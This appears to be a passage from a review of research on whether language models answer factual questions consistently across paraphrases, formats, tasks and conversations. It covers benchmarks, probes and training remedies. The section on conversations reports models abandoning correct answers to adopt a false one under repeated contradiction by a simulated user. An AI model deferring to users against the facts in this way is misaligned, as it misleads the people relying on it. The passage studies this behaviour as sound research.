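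GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, for example by reordering clauses or making the wording more formal. The researchers threw out paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. They also turned off the random sampling that normally makes chatbots vary their replies, so any difference in the answers should come from the wording.

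They measured accuracy in several ways, four of which matter here:

- Original accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in the benchmark's own wording.
- Average accuracy is the mean over all the wordings of each question.
- All-correct accuracy is the share of questions that it gets right in every wording. This is a mastery rate with paraphrases in place of question forms.
- Any-correct accuracy is the share that it gets right in at least one wording.

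| Model and benchmark | Original | Average | All correct | Any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA was 37.4%, within a point of its original accuracy. The last two columns imply that it was always right on a quarter of the questions, never right on about half, and right on only some wordings of the remaining 24%. To reach that average, it must have been right on about half of the wordings of those mixed questions. A test that uses only one wording would therefore mark it right on roughly half of them.

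Asking each question in a single wording gives a good estimate of a model's average accuracy. But for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the resulting score is 13 points higher than the share of questions the model reliably gets right, and 11 points lower than the share it can get right under at least one wording.

The total barely changes because gains and losses cancel out. Faghih and colleagues compared each original answer with the most common verdict across the wordings. GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had first got right and gained 7.2% of those it had got wrong. Each change comes to about 4% of all questions, because the model had first got more questions wrong than right. Memorising benchmark questions could explain the losses but not the gains.

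Some of the variation is in whether a model answers at all. The graders marked each SimpleQA answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and 29.7% of GPT-4.1's question sets received more than one verdict. (Another breakdown in the paper implies about 39%.) GPT-4o did not attempt 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrases, while its share of wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%. Part of its small loss in accuracy may therefore come from attempting fewer questions.

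The 24-point gap between GPT-4.1's all-correct and any-correct accuracy could widen if researchers added questions, because all-correct accuracy, like any mastery rate, can never rise with more questions, and any-correct accuracy can never fall.

#### When a paraphrase changes the question

A faulty paraphrase lowers all-correct accuracy much more than average accuracy. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, and their judgements matched the automatic checks for 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs. GSM8K questions had about eight paraphrases each. If 7.6% of those were faulty, spread at random, about half the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

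That may be partly why all the models that originally scored over 90% on GSM8K lost between four and six points on average. When the researchers applied a stricter filter, agreement with the human checkers rose to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original verdict differed from its most common one fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, but it hardly changed for weaker models such as GPT-3.5. Faulty paraphrases therefore can't explain most of the instability in the weaker models.

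Another reason for more caution about the mathematics results is that Faghih and colleagues give GPT-4.1's all-correct accuracy on GSM8K as 87.2% in one table and 70.0% in another. The lower figure fits their other measures of disagreement better. The two figures for MATH-500 are closer, at 88.1% and 84.6%. Any-correct accuracy was 96.5% on both benchmarks.

#### Multiple-choice benchmarks

Paraphrasing only the question has a similar effect. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, keeping the options and their order unchanged. On average, the 34 models tested gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

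Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. The researchers built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking a wording at random for every question, then compared each model's original score with the middle half of its scores on those versions. On MMLU, the original score was above that range for 28 of the 34 models, inside it for five and below it for one.

The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. So a benchmark with one wording per question is a reasonable way to compare models, even if it overstates what nearly all of them know.

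Consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the correlation was strongly positive (0.79). Lunardi and colleagues could not fully explain the negative correlation, but their accuracy table suggests that some of the weakest models may have always picked the same option number. Six of them have almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as would happen if each had answered this way. Such a model would be perfectly consistent, but its answers would show no knowledge.

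Researchers had noticed the problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues wrote 328 sentence patterns for a test called ParaRel. The patterns cover 38 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. According to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), ParaRel adds these patterns to LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank facts that Kassner and Schütze had earlier negated. A model is consistent if it fills the blank with the same word in every pattern for a given fact. Elazar and colleagues found poor consistency in every model they tested, though it varied a lot between relations.

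### The same fact in a longer answer

A person who asks a chatbot about a historical figure usually wants several facts at once. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether models still get a fact right when it is one of five in a longer answer. Its benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from among the most viewed pages and half from among the least viewed. For each topic, the model answers five short questions separately and one long question that asks for the same five facts.

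The researchers tested 16 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Nearly all of them were more accurate on the short questions. To see how often the two formats led to the same result, the researchers used two measures:

- Alignment is the share of facts for which both answers are right or both are wrong.
- Signed alignment counts +1 for a fact with two right answers, −1 for a fact with two wrong answers and 0 for a fact with one of each, then takes the average.

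Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model. But signed alignment ranged from −0.51 to −0.01, so every model got both answers wrong on more facts than it got both right.

Together, the two measures show what share of facts a model got right both times. If a is the share with two right answers and b the share with two wrong answers, alignment is a + b and signed alignment is a − b. For a model with 75% alignment, a signed alignment of −0.01 means that 37% of facts had two right answers and 38% had two wrong ones. For another model with the same alignment but a signed alignment of −0.51, the shares are 12% and 63%. Both models give mismatched answers on a quarter of the facts, but the first gets about three times as many facts right both times.

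The calculation above suggests that consistency does improve with model size, although Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude from the uniform alignment scores that this level of consistency is intrinsic to modern models and doesn't improve with size. The weaker model would be right about 25% of the time, so even unrelated answers would align on 63% of facts, because two wrong answers are so common. The stronger model would be right about half the time, and unrelated answers would align on only 50%. Both models align on 75% of facts, which is about 12 points above coincidence for the weaker model and 25 points above it for the stronger one.

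In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact the question asked for to 30.1% for the fifth. This may be because keeping track of several requests makes recall harder. But OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from the Wikipedia articles, and if it tended to begin with the best-known facts, the first would be easier in any format. Breaking down accuracy on the short questions by the same positions would distinguish between the two explanations.

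Right answers also came in runs. After four right answers in a row, a model got the next fact right 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy was 24%. The researchers call this momentum and suggest that success and failure reinforce themselves. Much of this effect could come from the mix of topics, since a model that has just got four facts right about a famous person will probably get the fifth right as well.

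The researchers also looked inside four of the models, switching off one component at a time to find the smallest set needed to produce each answer. When a model got a fact right in both formats, the sets for the short and long answers overlapped by 31.6%. When it got the fact right in only one format, they overlapped by 27.2%. A simple statistical model using several such similarity measures could tell the two groups of facts apart a little over three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. This suggests that the models sometimes retrieve the same fact by different internal routes, although the analysis covers only 240 facts and models with up to 4 billion parameters.

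### Facts joined by logic

Fact-checkers often have to judge claims that combine facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France and Rome is the capital of Italy". The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes a test by Ghosh and colleagues that checks whether a model's verdicts on such claims are logically consistent. A model that accepts two claims separately should accept them joined by "and", and a model that rejects both should reject them joined by "or". The test also checks that a model which accepts a claim, and accepts that this claim implies a second one, accepts the second.

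Ghosh and colleagues built three sets of claims from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between pairs of things. Mainstream models were often inconsistent on the complex claims. Their framework retrieves relevant facts for the model, so missing knowledge is a less likely cause of the inconsistency than it would be in a test of recall. Extra training on claims accompanied by such facts made the models more consistent.

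Even fairly accurate models can break these rules often. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If two true facts are joined by "and", the model's verdicts on the two facts and the combined statement would contradict each other in 25% of cases. A model that answers "true" to everything, however, obeys all three rules. Logical consistency, like consistency across paraphrases, is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

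### Several tasks for one fact or problem

PretexEval changed the structure of medical statements, but its main test always asked for a true-false judgement. *KGQuiz* (2023) changes the task as well. It takes facts from three areas of knowledge and tests 10 models on five tasks, in order of increasing complexity: judging a statement true or false, answering a multiple-choice question, filling a blank, correcting a factual error and writing an open-ended text. Some tasks were expected to be harder, so, as with MultifacetEval, a lower score on a later task is weak evidence of missing knowledge unless there is a way to tell whether the model doesn't know the fact or can't do the task.

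Mathematics makes that separation easier, because a word problem contains most of the information that the model needs. For MathCheck, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?*, started with 129 grade-school problems from GSM8K. (They are a different group from the one behind MultifacetEval.) One problem says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and asks for the total. MathCheck turns it into four tasks:

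| Task | What the model sees | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | The problem as it stands | 3 |
| Judge whether it has an answer | The problem without the amount of blue fibre | It has no answer |
| Judge a solution | A worked solution that arrives at 4 | Incorrect |
| Find the mistake | A worked solution with an error in it | The step where the error begins |

Each task also comes in four versions. The first uses the original problem, the second rewords it, and the third adds irrelevant details, in this case golden thread that the tailor decides not to use. The fourth asks something else about the same situation, such as how much blue fibre the robe takes if the total is 3. This gives 16 combinations per problem and 3,096 questions in all, which three graduate students checked.

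Leading models such as GPT-4o did well throughout, but many other model families scored markedly lower at finding errors in solutions than at ordinary problem-solving. Finding the first wrong step in someone else's solution is a different skill from solving the problem, and developers have trained models on far more problems to solve than solutions to mark. Poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the lower scores when a model can solve the original problem.

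MathCheck averages the scores for its tasks and versions and doesn't require a model to get all of them right, so the drops in models' scores don't come from all-correct scoring. But the tasks it averages have different chance levels.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, ICML 2025) changes the task the most. It tests concepts, which the researchers distinguish from facts. Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is a fact, while a haiku is a concept because it has rules that separate haikus from other poems.

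#### Why exams work for people

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition wrong and also write faulty haikus. An examiner therefore needs only enough questions to catch each common misunderstanding.

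The formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people actually hold, right or wrong. A keystone set S is a smallest set of items with this property:

If f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets every keystone right must therefore have the correct interpretation. But a language model's interpretation may lie outside H, so it could agree with f\* on every keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

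They conclude that exams for people are valid tests of models if models and people can have the same set of interpretations. Strictly, every interpretation a model can have only needs to be one that some person could have. Even that may not hold, because the questions that models and people find difficult overlap only partly, as in the Spanish and German medical exams.

The argument is sound if keystones exist, but real exams may not contain them. Students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so even a person's correct definition doesn't prove understanding.

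#### From definitions to examples

The experiment used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, write new examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but wrote lines that didn't follow it, then recognised that they didn't rhyme as required.

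The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model fails after defining the concept correctly. The researchers doubled the rate for classification, where guessing is right half the time, so that a rate of 1 means chance performance.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

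The doubling makes the numbers easy to misread. A rate of 0.55 means that the models classified about 72% of the examples correctly, not that they got more than half wrong. The paper says that only the classification rates were doubled, but at least one critic has halved all three rates, which makes the other two half what they should be.

A more serious objection is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples show that some of the models' failures are strange, but without human results we can't tell how often people would fail the same tasks, or how much of the 40% reflects a difference between models and people.

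The results by subject suggest that task difficulty matters a lot. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for writing examples was about 16% in psychology, 40% in literature and 71% in game theory. One game theory task asks for a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Someone who understands the idea could still make a mistake comparing nine outcomes. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing results, so the overall rate of 0.40 for editing mostly reflects that subject.

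For psychology, some of the correct answers are matters of opinion. The researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a particular bias, and the majority view counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with a psychologist who dissented.

Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether one correct definition is too small a test of understanding. In a simulation, they also required models to classify some examples correctly, and found that success on further examples rose only modestly. They describe a concept as understood if the model then answers ten more questions. If this means answering all ten correctly, the standard is very strict, since a model with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would meet it only 35% of the time.

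#### Disagreeing with one's own examples

A model might fail these tasks because it has one consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or because its ideas conflict. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models to write true and false examples of each concept, then asked in a separate prompt whether each example fit the concept. This test needs no human answer key. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which is doubled to give an incoherence score of 0.22.

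The three models trained in long reasoning did fairly well. Their self-contradiction scores, where lower is better, were 0.03 for o3-mini, 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.16 for o1-mini, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 also contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on, which scored 0.13.

The reasoning models did much worse on a second automatic test. Whenever a model got an MMLU question right, the researchers asked it to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade the answers. They also had it insert a subtle error into each answer and grade that version. The rate of unexpected grades, again doubled, was 0.62 overall and 0.66 for o3-mini. The models probably did worse because spotting a subtle error is harder than recognising an example.

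The researchers call this rate a lower bound on potemkin understanding because the test misses cases in which a model wrongly approves its own mistake. But the test can also count failures that have little to do with the concept. If a model tries to insert an error but leaves the answer correct, and then grades the answer as correct, the test counts that as a failure.

In one published case, Claude was asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it.

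## Missing knowledge or failed access

Suppose a model picks levodopa from a list of drugs for Parkinson's disease, then judges the statement "Levodopa is a common medication for Parkinson's disease" false. There are three main explanations:

- Missing knowledge: The model never learned the fact. It got the first question right by luck or through a shortcut, such as ruling out the other drugs.
- Failed access: The model has stored the fact, but the second question doesn't bring it out.
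- Failed task: The model retrieves the fact but goes wrong in using it, for instance by overlooking a "not", leaving out one of several right options, or replying in a format that the grader rejects.

A low mastery rate is compatible with all of these explanations. The difference matters to developers because more medical text in training could supply a missing fact but would do little for a model that overlooks "not".

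### Tests that separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results when researchers supply the fact or change the question.

| Test | Missing knowledge | Failed access | Failed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the fact in the prompt and repeat the question | Right | Right | Still wrong |
| Use the same question form for facts the model surely knows | Right | Mostly right | Often wrong |
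| Let the model think first, or reword the question | Still wrong | Often right | Right only if this makes the task easier |
| Repeat the first question without its options | Wrong | Often right | Right |

The simplest control is to give the model the fact. When Li and colleagues did this, GPT-4o judged nearly all of their medical statements correctly, so its original errors came mostly from missing knowledge or failed access. The models that answered "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain failed at the task instead, since they plainly knew the capital.

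However, this control can miss a problem. A model may recall a fact when asked, and handle the task when given the fact, but still be unable to do both in one step. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) shows this with small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models could give almost everyone's birth month. The researchers then trained them to say whether a person's birth month was an even number, using questions about 10,000 people. On questions about other people, a model was right 75.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A model that had learned to write down the month before answering was right 94.2% of the time.

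Comparing two people's university subjects by an invented ranking was much harder. After training on 50,000 people, the model was right 53.9% of the time without writing down the subjects and 99.6% of the time when it wrote them down. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in 2023. It gave the correct birth dates for the celebrities in the test 99% of the time, but when comparing the dates of people born between 1900 and 1950, it was right only 71.1% of the time.

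To answer a true-false question without reasoning, a model must also retrieve a fact and judge a statement against it in one step. This may partly explain why reasoning models lost less accuracy on the reformulated medical questions.

### Right answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models store but don't output. They used about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. Three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each generated 1,000 answers to every question, and another model graded them.

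The researchers then scored every answer and measured how well the scores separated right from wrong. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends only on how the answers rank, so a badly placed threshold for calling something true can't lower it.

Some scores were external, meaning they used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would generate the answer and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after it has processed the question and an answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't learn the tested facts.

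One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs by generation probability, in five by "True" probability and in all eight by the probe.

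On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, and the researchers don't know why.

For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. The researchers added the right answer to the list, and for 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. A benchmark would count the facts in that 9% as unknown to the model, no matter how many times the model answered. A random ranking would also sometimes put the right answer first, but rarely if the model had produced many different wrong ones.

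The probe shows that a model's internal state contains information about the right answer, but not that the model could use that information if someone asked differently. The questions were also obscure, since the models normally got only 21.2% right. Picking the answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list.

#### What thinking brings out

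*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, tested whether models can recall more of their stored facts by reasoning first. It used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the parameters stay the same. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about people and things.

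The filler contains no facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors it fixed. Repeating "Let me think." helped more than including it once, which suggests that the extra computation matters. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 filler tokens, then shrank.

Real reasoning helped more than filler, apparently because the model recalled related facts on the way to the answer. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the same model with its reasoning off. These facts alone produced most of the benefit of reasoning. But models can invent facts while reasoning, and when they did, their final answers were wrong more often.

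### How much the leading models have stored

Researchers can't attach probes to commercial models whose internals are secret, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* infers what a model has stored from its behaviour. Its benchmark asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can complete the original passage, or answer a question placed at the end of it, in more than half of its attempts. It counts as knowing the fact if it also passes four ordinary questions, two in each direction, without the passage.

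GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. For small models, missing knowledge was the main problem. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the one with 27 billion.

Some of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the scoring. A model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two questions, but as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. If it passed each question for 92% of the facts and its failures were independent, it would count as storing 99% of the facts and knowing only 72%. The long passages may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the text.

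Other results are harder to explain by scoring. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely viewed ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from options. Thinking let the leading models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they didn't seem to have stored.

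Rewording a question had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. The tests compared overall distributions of scores, in which gains and losses can cancel out, so this result does not contradict the unstable answers that Faghih and colleagues found.

### When a conversation changes the answer

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) examines models that give up a right answer under pressure. Its benchmark has 1,500 open factual questions. Each model is tested only on questions it answers correctly in both the original wording and a paraphrase, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. A simulated user then contradicts the model in up to four messages until it adopts a particular false answer. From that point, the researchers continue the conversation in several separate ways.

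Llama 3.2 3B qualified on 313 questions and adopted the false answer on 300 of them. When asked those 300 again, it answered 24 correctly in the same conversation and 267 correctly in a new one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B adopted the false answer almost as often, on 62 of 67 questions, but it answered all 62 correctly when asked again in the same conversation. A test that ended when the model adopted the false answer would have made the two models look about equally reliable.

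The final question was worded differently in the two kinds of conversation, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with 46 other cases for Llama, changing only what came before the final question.

| What came before the final question | Right answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the false correction | 16 |
| The original question and the model's right answer | 32 |
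| The original question and a neutral reply | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so the fact was still there when the model gave the wrong answer. But the experiment can't show whether Llama failed to access the fact or retrieved it and deferred to the user anyway. Dutta and colleagues don't examine how the models store facts. The same comparison showed no significant effect for the Qwen and DeepSeek models after correction for multiple tests, so the result may be specific to Llama.

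A model that fails to give the correct answer after such a conversation isn't always repeating the false one. In an earlier set of 126 cases from five models, 58 final answers were not correct. The models repeated the false answer in 20 of these and declined to answer or hedged in 36.

The wording of the pressure also affected how often models gave false answers. Twelve alternatives to the standard contradiction lowered the rate of false answers by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, the effects of individual versions ranged from a 22-point decrease to an 8-point increase. Spreading the pressure over several messages, instead of putting it all in the last one, raised that model's rate of false answers by 27 points.

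Some apparent failures were only a matter of format. The grader marked the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrong on eight questions in a new conversation, but three of those answers were correct. The model had given them in full sentences, and the grader accepted only short answers.

### Stable and unstable internal states

If failed access causes some contradictions, the model's internal state may differ between the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested this with EpiStableBench, which has 4,411 facts and mathematics problems and 76,766 versions of the questions. The versions change the wording, format, surrounding text or language. The researchers tested 16 open models and measured how stable each item was in four steps:

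1. They record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it answers each version.
2. They subtract the shift that a kind of change causes for all items, such as the general effect of asking in another language.
3. They measure how far the state still is from the state for the original question.
4. They divide this by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind, to get d.

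The stability score is 1/(1 + d), averaged in a way that limits the influence of extreme values. A score of 1 means the state didn't move, and 0.5 means it moved as far as the usual distance to a different item. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, so its states typically moved further than that.

To see whether stability predicts accuracy, the researchers used only items that a model had answered correctly in the original version. They calculated stability from three of the four kinds of change and accuracy from the remaining one, then repeated this so that each kind was used once to measure accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 83.8% of the changed questions correctly for items with stable states and 66.3% for items with unstable ones.

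This correlation may not be causal. Rare facts, for example, might have less stable states and be harder to recall for some other reason. Stability is also a poor way to compare models. From the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 32-billion-parameter one, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while stability fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

Shi and colleagues also replaced the model's internal state for a changed question with its state for the original version. In the last quarter of the model's layers, this restored the right answer in 87% of cases, compared with 7% when they inserted the state from a different fact of the same kind. The states in these layers therefore carry the answer, but the result doesn't show why they differ between versions.

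A second intervention, which uses a method called ROME to overwrite facts in a model, is more informative about stability. When the researchers chose the edits with stability in mind, the share of rephrased questions that LLaMA 2 7B answered with the new fact rose from 67.4% to 75.8%. Success on the edited wording stayed at 99.9%, so the gain came from making the same fact easier to access.

### How training could cause the gap

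Predicting the next word of a text is a different task from answering questions about it. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tests the effect of this difference, using the same kind of invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers first trained a small model on everyone's biographies, then trained it to answer questions about half the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, for whom it had been trained only on the biographies.

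| Biographies of each person in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and in different orders | 96.6% |

A model trained on one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly but could seldom answer a question about it. It did best on birth dates, answering 33% correctly, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name. A larger model and over a thousand passes through the text didn't solve the problem.

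Probes of the model's internal states suggest why. When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify a person's employer only at the word just before the employer's name, because the model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. When it was trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could identify all six facts soon after the person's name, before the text had stated any of them. A question usually gives only the name, so it can bring out facts linked to the name but not facts linked to the preceding sentences.

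If large models learn in the same way, they should most easily recall medical facts that many writers have stated in different ways. That fits the results for popular and rare Wikipedia pages. However, the experiment used tiny models and artificial text, and real facts rarely occur in just one wording. Varied biographies of some people also made facts about others easier to extract, so a large model may need less variety for each fact than these figures suggest.

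Practice with questions also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person. They compare this to studying to pass the test, because the model learned from the questions first and later connected them to the biographies.

Such practice may not carry over to other question forms. In the experiment on even and odd birth months, models that had already practised stating people's details did barely better than models that hadn't (76.4% against 75.9% after practice on 10,000 people). Training a model to write down the fact first didn't help much when it had to answer without that step. These results make it plausible that a model with much practice on multiple-choice questions could still be weak on true-false or multiple-answer ones, as Zhou and colleagues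 suggested. But Allen-Zhu and Li didn't train models on multiple choice, so their results support that explanation only indirectly.

### What helps

The biography experiments suggest that developers should rewrite important training texts in several ways and include questions early in training. Allen-Zhu and Li report that even a small model can do the rewriting, because it doesn't need to know the facts.

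Developers can also train a finished model on reworded questions. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. The table shows accuracy and how much it varied between three wordings of a question. Choi reports the variation on a logarithmic scale, but the table gives it as the average standard deviation in percentage points.

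| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Variation before | Variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
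| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The training made answers more consistent in five of the six cases, but Llama became less accurate at mathematics and Mistral became less consistent. Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated. Choi built the test from questions that the original Llama model answered inconsistently, so almost any change to that model would likely make its answers to them more consistent.

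Other methods do not change the model's parameters. Faghih and colleagues had seven models write their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of them, but so did the share of wrong answers, because the models declined to answer less often.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
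| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0% | 5.8% | 39.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo gained 3 points in correct answers and 29 in wrong ones, so most of its extra attempts were wrong guesses. GPT-4.1's result is better evidence of improved access, since its wrong answers hardly increased. GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers, but it was right on 49% of the questions it attempted, up from 45%.

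Thinking before answering is a better-supported remedy, and developers may be able to improve it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't reason their best by default when recalling a fact. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can teach them to recall more.

One remedy for errors that come from the conversation is to discard it and ask again. Dutta and colleagues tried this with two small models. Whenever a model changed its answer, they asked it the original question and a paraphrase in new conversations, and kept the result only if the two answers agreed. This reduced the cases in which a false answer persisted from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user had given a genuine correction, the number of right final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations discarded the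 correction too.
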